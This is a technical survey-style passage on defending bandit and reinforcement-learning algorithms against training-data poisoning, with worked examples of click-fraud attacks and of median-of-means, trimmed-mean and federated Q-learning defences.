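# Subsampled base learners and median-style aggregation as a defence against data poisoning in sequential decision-making

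## Sequential decisions and poisoned data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning system. It is particularly dangerous when the system learns by making a sequence of decisions, because each decision determines what the system observes next, and an early mistake can prevent it from collecting the observations that would have corrected that mistake. One family of defences trains several learning algorithms on different parts of the data and combines their outputs, so that the few algorithms affected by the attack cannot determine the outcome.

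### Bandits, policies and episodes

The simplest sequential problem is the multi-armed bandit. A learner faces K actions, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. In each of T rounds it picks one arm and sees the reward of that arm alone. Online advertising is a standard example, and Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) used it to motivate their model of attack in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. For each page view a platform picks an advertisement, and a click counts as a reward of 1. The platform does not know the click rates, so it has to divide its page views between the ad that has done best so far and ads it knows little about. Regret is the reward lost over the run compared with always showing the ad with the highest click rate. On clean data, good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero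 as T grows.

Now suppose that a visit lasts several pages. A loud ad on the first page may earn a click and also drive the visitor away before the second. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes problems of this kind. It has states (here, the page the visitor is on and the ads already seen), actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. One visit is an episode of H steps, after which a new visitor arrives and the state resets. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value function gives the total reward to expect from a given state onwards. The best achievable values follow from a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the episode:

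$$Q_h(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(x')], \qquad V_h(x) = \max_a Q_h(x,a)$$

Here r(x,a) is the average reward of action a in state x, x′ is the next state, and V is zero after the last step. Each application of this formula, called a Bellman update, re-estimates an action's value from its reward and the estimated value of the next state. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. With more steps, poisoned data that gives a late state a false value can also distort the value of every earlier state that leads to it.

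A platform that adjusts its choices as the clicks come in is learning online. In offline learning, it instead gives a log of past visits to an algorithm that never shows an ad during training. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a dataset as a collection of trajectories, each the full record of one episode, or equivalently as a collection of single transitions (state, action, next state, reward). Some unknown earlier policy produced them. Offline learning spares visitors the trial and error, but the algorithm cannot check a suspicious-looking record by showing the ad again.

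### Poison, noise and other attacks

In click fraud, a bot can repeatedly make searches that trigger a competitor's ad without ever clicking on it, so that the ad looks worthless. Another bot can repeatedly click on its owner's ad. The learner treats these visits like any other data.

Random noise is a much milder problem than poisoning because its errors tend to cancel, so the average of n honest clicks differs from the true rate by roughly 1/√n. An attacker can make all the errors point in the same direction and choose when they arrive.

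Poisoning also differs from attacks on a finished policy. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, separate training-time attacks, which change what the agent learns, from test-time attacks, which feed false inputs to a trained agent without changing its policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise puts poisoning and evasion in separate classes. In a third kind of attack, model poisoning, the attacker edits the learned parameters directly. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat, because the attacker needs access only to the data stream. Splitting the data among several learners defends against that attacker but does nothing against one who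 can rewrite the learners themselves.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can make two popular, undefended bandit algorithms choose a bad target arm in almost every round. Over T rounds, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only as log T. The attacker lowers the rewards of all the other arms and leaves the target's unchanged. Once the attack works, the learner rarely tries the other arms, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change in nearly every round. In one simulation with two arms, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

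Some environments are far harder to attack than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether an attacker can force a chosen policy on the learner with a small budget in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in a list of features. The attacker can do so exactly when some false rewards would make that policy strictly best while leaving the rewards the policy itself collects unchanged. Otherwise, the attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner with no defence. For example, suppose an ad's click rate is proportional to a single feature, and the attacker's ad has half as much of that feature as its rival. Any linear reward model that fits the true clicks on the attacker's ad then gives the rival twice the click rate, so no such false rewards exist. This protects only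 against an attacker who wants one particular policy followed nearly all the time. An attacker who only wants the platform to lose clicks may still succeed.

### What the attacker changes, spends and sees

Rewards are the most studied target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also lists attacks that change the agent's action before it takes effect, and attacks on the transitions, which determine the next state. An attacker who is present during data collection can do more than one who tampers with the data afterwards. Liu and colleagues point out that one step altered during collection changes everything that follows it in the episode, so they count this damage in whole trajectories and count later tampering in single transitions.

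The attacker may also control entire agents. If the platform runs a server in each of N regions and the servers pool their logs, an attacker who hijacks one server can add any records to the pool. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) shows that when every agent adds every shared observation to its own data, even one unit of corruption at one agent does N units of damage across the team.

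Papers measure the amount of corruption by the corruption level C, which is a total over the run, or by the corruption fraction ε, which is the share of samples, trajectories or agents that the attacker controls. They define C differently. In the 2018 bandit paper, Lykouris and colleagues summed the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner pulled that arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) sums only the changes to the arms pulled. For MDPs, *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) counts corrupted episodes, in which the attacker may replace rewards and transitions at will. If an attacker hijacks ten visits of five pages each, C is 10 when counting episodes and up to 50 when summing changes to the clicks. In a log of 100,000 visits, ε is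 0.01%.

What the attacker sees before acting matters as much as the budget. In the 2018 model the attacker knows the probability with which the learner will show each ad, but has to fix the corruption before the learner draws one. The 2019 model is similar: the attacker sees the learner's randomised policy and the history, and then decides whether to corrupt the coming episode. The attacker of Jun and colleagues acts after seeing both the chosen arm and its reward. (Names for these attackers vary. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, call the one who commits first "weak", while Wang and colleagues call the same attacker "medium". Both call the other one "strong".)

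An attacker who moves after the learner can do more damage with the same budget. To keep a randomising learner away from the best ad, this strong attacker has to spoil the ad's reward only in the rounds that show it, while an attacker who moves first has to spoil it in every round. For a known budget C, Wang and colleagues found that the strong attacker adds regret of order KC, compared with order C for the attacker who moves first. Di and Gu describe a related danger in algorithms that divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If an ad appears in 1% of rounds, each observed reward is multiplied by 100, and a strong attacker can use its whole budget in those rounds. Di and Gu's own algorithm avoids these weights and achieves the best possible dependence on C, up to logarithmic factors, but it has to know C beforehand.

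A guarantee means little unless we know which attacker it assumes. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) observes that work on robust bandits typically assumes a weaker attacker than work on attacks does. For example, the defence of Lykouris and colleagues (2018) relies on hiding from the attacker which arm the learner draws, but the attacker of Jun and colleagues (2018) sees the draw.

### How a few early lies remove the best arm

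Active arm elimination is the algorithm from which much of the later work starts. The learner keeps an active set, the actions it still regards as possibly optimal, which at first contains every ad. It shows the active ads in turn and records each ad's average reward and its number of showings, n. Around each average it draws a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true click rate. One width that works on clean data is

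$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}$$

on either side of the average, where δ is the acceptable probability of error. The interval narrows as n grows. When one ad's average exceeds another's by more than the two widths together, the learner drops the worse ad from the active set and never shows it again. With a gap of Δ between their click rates, a bad ad survives for roughly log(T)/Δ² showings and costs Δ each time, so its contribution to regret is of order log(T)/Δ.

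Dropping an arm permanently makes the method efficient. For two arms, the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a regret of order √(t log T) at every round t, whereas a learner that first explores for a fixed period has regret that grows as T^(2/3).

In a simple example, ad A has a click rate of 50% and ad B has one of 30%, both far above real rates to keep the arithmetic small. With a million page views and δ = 1%, the width is about √(19.8/n). If the observed averages equal the true click rates, the learner drops B after some 2,000 showings of each ad, having lost about 400 clicks.

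Now suppose bots supply the first 160 page views, never clicking on A and always clicking on B. After 80 showings of each, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. Each interval extends 0.498 to either side, so the two half-widths add up to 0.995, just less than the difference of 1, and the learner drops A. The remaining 999,840 page views all go to B, at a loss of 0.2 clicks each, or about 200,000 in all. Compared with what real visitors would have done, the bots withheld about 40 clicks and faked about 56, so C is roughly 96.

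Raising T from a million to a billion would only raise the number of bot visits needed from 160 to 214. Lykouris and colleagues pointed out the general pattern in 2018. Corrupting the first O(log T) rounds is enough to eliminate the best arm, and the algorithm cannot recover. The same attack would barely affect a learner that kept showing both ads equally, since 80 false zeros among 500,000 showings lower A's average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The attack does damage because the algorithm acts on the false data when it has little other data.

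Algorithms that never eliminate an arm can have the same weakness. One is UCB, a popular algorithm that always picks the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. When Jun and colleagues attacked it over ten million rounds, it chose the worse arm in all but two of them. Without the attack, it chose that arm 156 times. The attacker altered rewards heavily near the start and little afterwards.

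The most direct fix is to widen every interval by C/n. With C = 100, the extra width after 80 showings is 1.25, more than any difference between two click rates, so the bots' attack fails. But this method requires a value for C, and the wider intervals slow learning even when nobody attacks. In the example, the learner would need about 3,700 clean showings of each ad to drop B, up from 2,000.

### Many base learners

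The alternative is to run several learning algorithms, called base learners, each on its own subsample of the data. This can help for two reasons, which lead to different ways of combining the results. The first is that a majority of the learners can be kept clean. If the data is partitioned so that each sample reaches exactly one base learner, 50 corrupted samples can affect at most 50 of 101 learners. At least 51 learners then receive only clean data, so a vote or median of all the outputs stays within the range of the clean ones. The basic case is median-of-means, which takes the median of averages computed within separate blocks of data. The second reason does not require a clean majority. If the total corruption is C and the system consults a base learner at random in one round out of C, that learner meets about one unit of corruption on average, provided that the attacker cannot tell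 in advance which rounds those will be. This learner is slow but nearly clean, so when it eliminates an arm, faster learners that have received more corrupted data must drop that arm too. Layered elimination runs a series of these learners at different rates, for cases where C is unknown, and does not use a median.

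## The median of estimates from separate blocks of data

The simplest base learner estimates one number, such as the average reward of an arm, by averaging the samples it receives. Median-of-means runs many of these learners on a partition of the data. It shuffles n samples, deals them into B disjoint blocks of k samples each, averages within every block, and takes the median of the averages:

$$\hat\mu = \operatorname{median}(\bar X_1, \dots, \bar X_B), \qquad \bar X_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{block } j} X_i$$

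The median of block averages is the ordinary median when each block holds one sample, and the ordinary average when there is only one block. The nine samples 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5, 5 and 1,000 have an average of about 116. Split in order into blocks of three, they have block averages of 5, 5 and about 337, and the median of those is 5.

Nemirovsky and Yudin gave an early version of median-of-means in their book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*. The bibliography of *Algorithms of Robust Stochastic Optimization Based on Mirror Descent Method* (2019) dates the Russian original to 1979 and the English translation to 1983. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, credit several other groups with versions of the idea. They treat it mainly as protection against the rare, very large values that can spoil an average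 even when every sample is honest. Suppose we have 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 1, know nothing else about their distribution, and accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The best general guarantee for the ordinary average is an error of at most 10, while median-of-means guarantees an error of at most about 0.21.

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, applied a similar method to almost any computation and called it "sample and aggregate". The method runs the computation on many small random subsamples, combines the outputs with a median or a substitute for one, and adds some noise. They wanted to publish a result, such as the centres of the clusters in a database, without revealing much about any one person's record. To do this, they had to keep any single record from changing the result much, which a defence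 against poisoning must also do.

### Why the median resists, and when it does not

The argument for using the median against an attacker assumes that fewer than half of the blocks contain a corrupted sample (the clean-majority condition), that the averages of the clean blocks are close to the true mean, and that the outputs can be ordered. The clean majority keeps the median within the range of the clean averages. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), which uses median-of-means to combine value estimates from many agents, concludes from this that if every clean sample lies between −b and b, then so does the median, however extreme the corrupted samples are.

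If clean blocks are not in the majority, the attacker can set the median to any value. This can happen even when the attacker's total budget is small. In the earlier advertising example, every page view came from a bot until the learner dropped ad A, so no block could have been clean at that point. A learner that makes irreversible choices needs a clean majority in the data it has at each choice, not just over the whole run.

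The median can also be wrong when every block is clean. Suppose each block is the log of one region, and three equally large regions have click rates of 1%, 2% and 9%. The overall rate is 4%, but the median is 2%. Shuffling the samples before dividing them into blocks removes this error, but not an error that all the blocks share because each has too little data. So the corrupted blocks and the clean blocks whose averages are far off in the same direction must together make up less than half of the total.

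A median requires values that can be put in order, and the learners' outputs are harder to order when they are more complicated than a single number. Suppose that three learners each recommend how to divide page views among three ads, and each gives all the views to a different ad. Taking the median separately for each ad then gives every ad a share of zero. Statisticians have proposed several medians for vectors, and Lugosi and Mendelson name five in their survey, but none is standard.

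Nissim and colleagues offer a substitute for the median that needs only a distance between outputs. For each output, their method finds the radius needed to contain slightly more than half of all the outputs, then chooses the output with the smallest radius. If two thirds of the outputs lie within a distance r of some point, the chosen output lies within 3r of that point. When the outputs are actions with no useful distance between them, a vote can replace the median.

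### How large a block can be

In a partition, the attacker's εn corrupted samples can spoil at most εn of the n/k blocks, so a clean majority is certain when

$$\varepsilon n < \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{k}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 1%, blocks must have fewer than 50 samples. This holds even if the attacker knows which sample goes to which block.

Suppose instead that the learner draws each subsample at random, independently of the others, and the attacker has to commit before the draw. A subsample of size k is clean with probability about (1−ε)^k. At ε = 1%, this exceeds one half for k up to 68. The limit is higher because several corrupted samples often fall into the same subsample, when one would be enough to spoil it. This advantage does not depend on overlap between subsamples, since a random partition has it too if the attacker does not know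 the assignment. With 10,000 samples in 200 blocks of 50, for example, 100 corrupted samples spoil only about 79 blocks on average.

Subsample sizes near k = 68 are impractical because barely more than half of the subsamples are clean on average, and it would take tens of thousands of them to be 95% sure that the clean ones are in the majority. At k = 50, about 60% are clean, and some 60 subsamples are enough for the same confidence.

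The advantage also disappears if the attacker learns the draws. With 101 subsamples, it needs only one corrupted sample in each of 51. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguish between attackers who know the learner's randomness and those who don't in their theory of classification. They prove that robust learning is possible when the attacker does not know the randomness and can change only a vanishing share of the data. This result includes no certificate, which is a computed guarantee that a prediction survives any poisoning up to a stated size. Their result for the better-informed attacker does include certificates, and it builds on earlier work that partitions the training data.

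Nissim and colleagues do give a bound for overlapping subsamples that holds whatever the attacker knows. If they draw m random subsamples of size n/m, then with high probability no record appears in more than √m of them. This protects against far fewer corrupted records than a partition does. If m = 1,000 and two thirds of the clean outputs are accurate, the median withstands arbitrary changes to 166 outputs. That covers 166 corrupted records in a partition, but only five with overlapping subsamples, where one record might affect 31 outputs.

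### A worked example

Suppose we have 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker controls 100 of them. The ordinary average has no protection, so if the attacker sets its samples to 1,000, the average moves by about 10.

With blocks of 10, the attacker can spoil 100 of the 1,000 blocks by placing one corrupted sample in each. If the attacker makes those 100 averages enormous, they rank above all the clean ones. The median is then the 500th smallest of the 900 clean averages, which is the 55.6th percentile of their distribution instead of the 50th. If the block averages follow a normal distribution, that percentile lies 0.14 standard deviations above the centre. The standard deviation of an average of 10 samples is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316, so the median moves by about 0.044.

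With blocks of 25, the attacker can spoil 100 of 400 blocks, and the median becomes the 200th of 300 clean averages, which is 0.43 standard deviations above the centre. The standard deviation of the clean averages has fallen to 0.2, but the median still moves further, by about 0.086. With blocks of 50, the attacker can spoil half of them, and there is no guarantee. Blocks of 49 leave a clean majority of 104 to 100, but the attacker can push the median almost to the highest clean average, an error of nearly 0.3.

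These figures assume that the attacker chooses blocks independently of their clean averages. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, let the attacker inspect all the data before deciding which samples to replace. It can then pick blocks with averages below the median and move them above it. This does more damage than corrupting blocks at random, because some randomly chosen blocks would already be above the median. Their bound puts the median at the 1/2 + εk point of the clean block averages, apart from sampling error. In the example, that is the 60% point for blocks of 10 and the 75% point for blocks of 25, so the shifts grow to 0.080 and 0.135.

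Smaller blocks always seem to be better for normal data, but this depends on the data being symmetric. With blocks of one sample, the estimate is the ordinary median, and the less informed attack moves it by only 0.013. Many quantities, such as waiting times or customer spending, have a long tail on one side, and their median is not their mean. An exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1 has a median of 0.69, so the ordinary median would be wrong by 0.31 even with no attacker present and no matter how much data we had.

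Averaging within blocks makes the distribution more symmetrical, and for exponential data this bias shrinks roughly as 1/(3k). The attacker can push in the same direction as the bias, so the two errors add up:

| Samples per block | Blocks | Share the attacker can spoil | Shift from the attack | Median's own bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.013 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.077 |
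| 25 | 400 | 25% | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 200 | 50% | no limit | 0.007 | no limit |

(The shifts treat the block averages as normal and leave out ordinary sampling noise, which is about 0.01 here. An exact calculation for exponential data changes the sums only slightly.)

The error is smallest at an intermediate block size, about 11 in this example. As long as only a small share of the blocks is corrupted, the shift from the attack grows roughly as ε√k and the bias falls as 1/k, where k is the block size. The two balance when k is proportional to ε^(−2/3), which gives an error of order ε^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas proved that median-of-means achieves this rate on distributions that may be skewed but have light tails, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare. They also proved that for some of these distributions, no block size gives a better rate.

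### When only the variance is known

The example relied on knowing the shape of the distribution. If we know only that the variance σ² is finite, we can still use Chebyshev's inequality, by which a clean block average is more than 2σ/√k away from the true mean at most a quarter of the time. Choose k = 1/(8ε), so that the attacker can spoil at most an eighth of the blocks. Even in the worst case, about three eighths of the averages are then corrupted or far off. That is less than half, so with enough blocks the median very probably lies within

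$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{k}} = 2\sigma\sqrt{8\varepsilon} \approx 5.7\,\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

of the truth. Longer blocks would have more accurate averages, but the clean majority limits their length to something proportional to 1/ε, and the error of an average falls only as the square root of its length. This is where the √ε comes from.

Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker's share grows with it. de Juan and Mazuelas give the error, up to a constant factor, as

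$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with probability 1−δ. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the second term overtakes the first at about 370 samples. With 10,000 samples the terms are 0.019 and 0.1.

No other estimator can improve on √ε by more than a constant factor unless it assumes more about the data. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows why with a simple example. With ε = 1% and σ = 1, a sample is +10 with probability 0.5%, −10 with probability 0.5%, and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0. Among 10,000 samples there are about 50 of each extreme value. The attacker changes every +10 into a 0, using about half its budget. The result looks exactly like honest data from a distribution with a mean of −0.05. Any estimator gives the same answer whether the true mean is 0 or −0.05, so it must be wrong by at least 0.025 in one of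 the two cases.

A block size chosen for this worst case gives a larger error than necessary when the data is better behaved. When only the variance is known, one of the block sizes that de Juan and Mazuelas allow is 1/(2.5ε), or 40 in the example. On normally distributed data, an attacker that does not choose its blocks by their averages could then move the median by about 0.15, twelve times as far as with blocks of one. They proved that block sizes of this order leave an error of order √ε on every distribution with a finite third moment, however well behaved. The right block size therefore depends on the shape of the data as well as on ε, and a user who knows neither has to guess.

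### How many blocks give a chosen confidence

Without corruption, the number of blocks needed depends only on δ, the acceptable probability of failure. The median is off by more than 2σ/√k only if at least half of the block averages are, and we expect at most a quarter of them to be. By a standard bound on coin flips, the probability of at least half being that far off is at most e^(−B/8), so B = 8 log(1/δ) blocks are enough. For δ = 5%, that is 24 blocks.

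Corruption adds a number of blocks that grows with the data. Maity and Mitra use

$$B = 8\varepsilon n + \tfrac{256}{7}\log(2/\delta),$$

rounded up, in their federated paper. The first term keeps the corrupted share below an eighth, and the second makes it unlikely that too many clean blocks are off by chance. In the example this gives 935 blocks of 10 samples. The recipe of de Juan and Mazuelas allows as few as 369 blocks of 27 for the same confidence. Both are correct. The gap between them comes from the constants in the proofs, which are too loose to settle the best choice for a particular dataset.

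The user has to choose δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson include a proof in their survey that, under only a finite-variance assumption, no single estimator can have the best possible form of guarantee at widely different confidence levels. If the third moment is also finite, a number of blocks proportional to √n works for a wide range of δ. But if a fixed fraction of the samples is corrupted, the corrupted samples soon outnumber these blocks as n grows.

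### What overlapping subsamples gain

Median-of-means is less precise than the ordinary average on clean data. According to the survey by Lugosi and Mendelson, its variance in large samples is π/2 ≈ 1.57 times that of the average, provided the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n.

Overlapping subsamples can recover nearly all of this loss. The averages of many random subsamples of the same dataset cluster around the average of the whole dataset, and their median lies close to it. For normal data, the median over all possible subsamples of size k has a large-sample variance k·arcsin(1/k) times that of the ordinary average. This factor is 1.57 for k = 1 and 1.002 for k = 10.

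Averaging over all possible subsamples of 10 from 10,000 samples is infeasible, and using a random selection of them adds noise. With 1,000 independent subsamples of 10, the variance is about 2.6 times that of the ordinary average, which is worse than a partition into 1,000 blocks. It takes about 2,800 subsamples to match the partition, and with 10,000 the variance is still 1.16 times that of the ordinary average. Computing that many averages takes little compute, but the extra subsamples may not be worth it if each one requires training another policy, particularly as the partition also has the stronger guarantee against an attacker who knows the assignment.

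### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean discards the most extreme samples on each side and averages the rest. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) remove εn + log(4/δ) samples from each end, rounding the second term up. In the example, that is 105 from each end. Any of the attacker's 100 samples that remain lie among values that honest samples might have had. The error has the best possible order under corruption when only the variance is known. The method also adapts automatically to data with lighter tails, where median-of-means would need a new block size.

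In the example, the trimmed mean does better than blocks of 10. On normal data, an attacker that replaces 100 samples without regard to their values can move the trimmed mean by about 0.027, compared with 0.044 for blocks of 10. On exponential data, the trimmed mean's total error is at most about 0.05, compared with 0.077. Only the ordinary median does better on normal data, at 0.013, but it fails badly if the data is skewed. Oliveira and colleagues note that Minsker has refined median-of-means so that its constants on clean data are nearly optimal, but that the trimmed mean is easier to compute.

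Trimming also requires a value for ε, although Lugosi and Mendelson show that an upper bound is enough for their version. The error then depends on that bound instead of the true corruption fraction. According to de Juan and Mazuelas, the known guarantees for the trimmed mean hold only up to a corruption fraction of about 13%, while their own guarantees for median-of-means extend to 40%.

If the range of honest values is known, an even simpler method is to move any sample outside the range to its nearest end and take the ordinary average (Maity and Mitra, 2026, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*). The error from corruption is then proportional to ε times the width of the range, rather than to √ε. Clicks are always 0 or 1, so an attacker with 1% of the samples can move a click rate by at most one percentage point, and neither blocks nor trimming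 is necessary.

Median-of-means is often not the best choice for estimating a single mean. Its advantage over trimming is that it doesn't require ranking individual samples, and logged transitions (state, action, reward and next state) have no natural ranking. The median compares only the outputs of the blocks, so any learning algorithm that produces a number can replace the average inside each block.

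## Medians inside the learning updates

We can take a median once, after several learners have finished training, or at every Bellman update during training. Suppose we split a log of page visits into 20 blocks, and ten corrupted records fall into ten different blocks. If we train a separate learner on each block, half of the learners train on a corrupted record. If we instead train a single learner on all 20 blocks, each update to the value of an action in a state takes the median of 20 estimates, one per block. If the ten corrupted records concern ten different states, each affects only one of the 20 estimates for its state, so the median stays within the range of the other 19 estimates.

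An attacker who aims all ten records at one state can still control that state's estimated value. Later updates use this false value to estimate the values of the states that lead to it, so the damage depends on how errors accumulate.

### How errors accumulate

Most work on this kind of aggregation replaces episodes of fixed length with an endless run in which later rewards count for less. A reward received t steps from now has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total. The Bellman update becomes

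$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow r(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(x',a')\big].$$

Q-learning is the standard algorithm that repeats this update using observed transitions. Its simplest form keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair.

Suppose every entry is within e of its correct value. An exact update multiplies the old values by γ, so afterwards every entry is within γe. If bad data also shifts each update by up to W, the largest error after update j obeys

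$$e_{j+1} \le \gamma e_j + W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_j \le \gamma^j e_0 + \frac{W}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9, W = 0.1 and an initially correct table, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271 and levels off at 1. At γ = 0.99 it levels off at 10. The bound is exact for an action that always returns to the same state. If the learner overestimates that action's reward by 0.1 per step, it overestimates the action's value by 0.1/(1−γ). Without discounting, in episodes of H steps, the errors can add up to HW.

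A single bad update does little lasting harm, since each later update shrinks the error by a factor of γ. But an offline learner uses the same log for every update, so a corrupted record can shift all of them in the same direction.

Taking medians preserves this shrinking. If every value in the table changes by at most e, each block's average changes by at most e, and so does the median of those averages. The learner can therefore repeat a median-based update until the values settle, as it would with the ordinary update.

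### The median-of-means Bellman operator

Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, use a median-of-means update to estimate the value of a fixed policy. They assume a simulator that supplies N independent samples of the next state and reward for each of D states. For each state, their method splits the samples into K equal blocks, averages the current values of the next states within each block, and takes the median of these averages. It then multiplies the median by the discount factor γ and adds the state's average reward. The method repeats this update until the values stop changing.

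The median is meant to handle rare events with very large values. Suppose one transition in 100,000 leads to a state worth 10,000, which adds 0.1 to the true average. A sample of 10,000 transitions has about a one-in-ten chance of including such a transition. A single occurrence raises the ordinary average by 1 instead of 0.1, an error of 0.9. If we split the sample into 20 blocks of 500, it raises one block's average by 20 but hardly affects the median of the block averages, which is then too low by only about 0.1.

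With K = 8 log(4D/δ) blocks, Pananjady and Wainwright proved that the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8D/\delta)}{N}}\,\big(\gamma\sigma + \rho\big)$$

with probability 1−δ, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value and ρ measures the noise in the rewards. The bound for ordinary averages has an extra term proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest state values. They also proved that on some problems the error of the ordinary method really does grow with this gap.

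All of this assumes honest data. The method takes an ordinary average of the rewards, so a single false reward of 1,000,000 among 10,000 samples shifts the update by 100. According to the paper, a slightly modified analysis would cover medians of rewards and transitions together. Even for the transitions, there are too few blocks to resist much poisoning. With 100 states and δ = 5%, the formula gives 72 blocks, and an attacker who puts one false transition from the same state into each of 36 blocks controls the median for that state. Those 36 transitions are 0.36% of 10,000 samples but only 0.0036% of a million, because the number of blocks does not grow with the data.

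### ROAM and ROOM

*Robust Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies medians to logged data. Its ROAM method uses a log produced by one policy to estimate how well another, the target policy, would perform. It splits the trajectories into K parts and runs any standard evaluation algorithm on each part. It takes the median of the K estimated values for every state and action, and averages these medians over the starting states and the target policy's actions. A second method, ROOM, looks for the best policy by training a learner on each part and, in each state, picking the action with the highest median value.

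In these basic versions, each learner trains to the end on its own block of data, so a corrupted trajectory can spoil an entire learner. Zhu and colleagues also tried taking the median at every iteration, so that the blocks share their progress after each step and no block has to support a full training run alone. In tests on Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this version gave the most accurate evaluations of the methods they compared. The corresponding version of ROOM also found better policies than basic ROOM, although they had no theoretical guarantee for it.

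ROOM can also replace the median with a lower quantile, to avoid actions that rarely appear in the log. Suppose five learners value a common action at 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and a rare one at 1, 2, 8, 9 and 12. The rare action has the higher median, 8 against 6. If we compare the second-lowest values instead, the common action ranks higher, 5 against 2.

The theory for ROAM requires independent transitions but allows rewards so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. The error falls as 1/√n if the variance is finite, and as n^(−1/3) if only moments up to order 1.5 are finite. One version of the results also requires the logged data to cover the situations that the chosen policy would reach. Another requires the true values to be a linear function of known features and a matrix computed from the data to be invertible.

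In a larger test, Zhu and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards in 15 standard datasets of simulated robot and kitchen tasks. On 14 of them, the median of learners trained on separate parts of the data scored higher than one learner trained on all of it. On one dataset of expert running, the single learner scored 61 and the median version 88. Averaging the learners gave only 22, because each had less data and an average does not remove extreme values. The exception was a dataset of expert hopping, where the single learner scored 33 and the median version 18. The lower-quantile version matched or beat the single learner on all 15.

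These experiments show protection against extreme noise, but none included an attacker who chose where to put it. For δ = 5%, the theory uses 30 parts however long the log is, so an attacker needs only 15 corrupted trajectories, one in each of 15 parts, to control the median. Using the lower quantile makes it even easier to make a good action look worthless. If ROOM used the third-lowest of 30 values, this would take only three corrupted parts, while making a bad action look good would take 28.

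### When only some agents are corrupt

In Robust Fed-Q, the federated algorithm of Maity and Mitra, M agents learn about the same environment and report to a central server. The algorithm assumes an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the agents, has full knowledge of the algorithm and the other agents' data, and can make the controlled agents send any numbers. Each agent has a simulator that supplies one next state for every state-action pair at each of T time steps.

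The algorithm divides the T steps into epochs of L steps each, and every epoch goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current Q-table to all agents.
2. Each honest agent leaves the table alone for L steps. It counts how often each pair leads to each next state and turns the counts into estimated probabilities.
3. The agent uses these probabilities to compute the Bellman update for every pair, and sends the results to the server.
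4. For each pair, the server takes the median-of-means of the M reported numbers, using buckets of agents as the blocks.
5. The server moves each entry of the table part of the way towards its median.

The server therefore updates the table only once per epoch. If most buckets are clean, each median stays within the range of possible honest values, so the table's values do too.

Maity and Mitra proved that, apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards, the final error is at most of order

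$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{MT}} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

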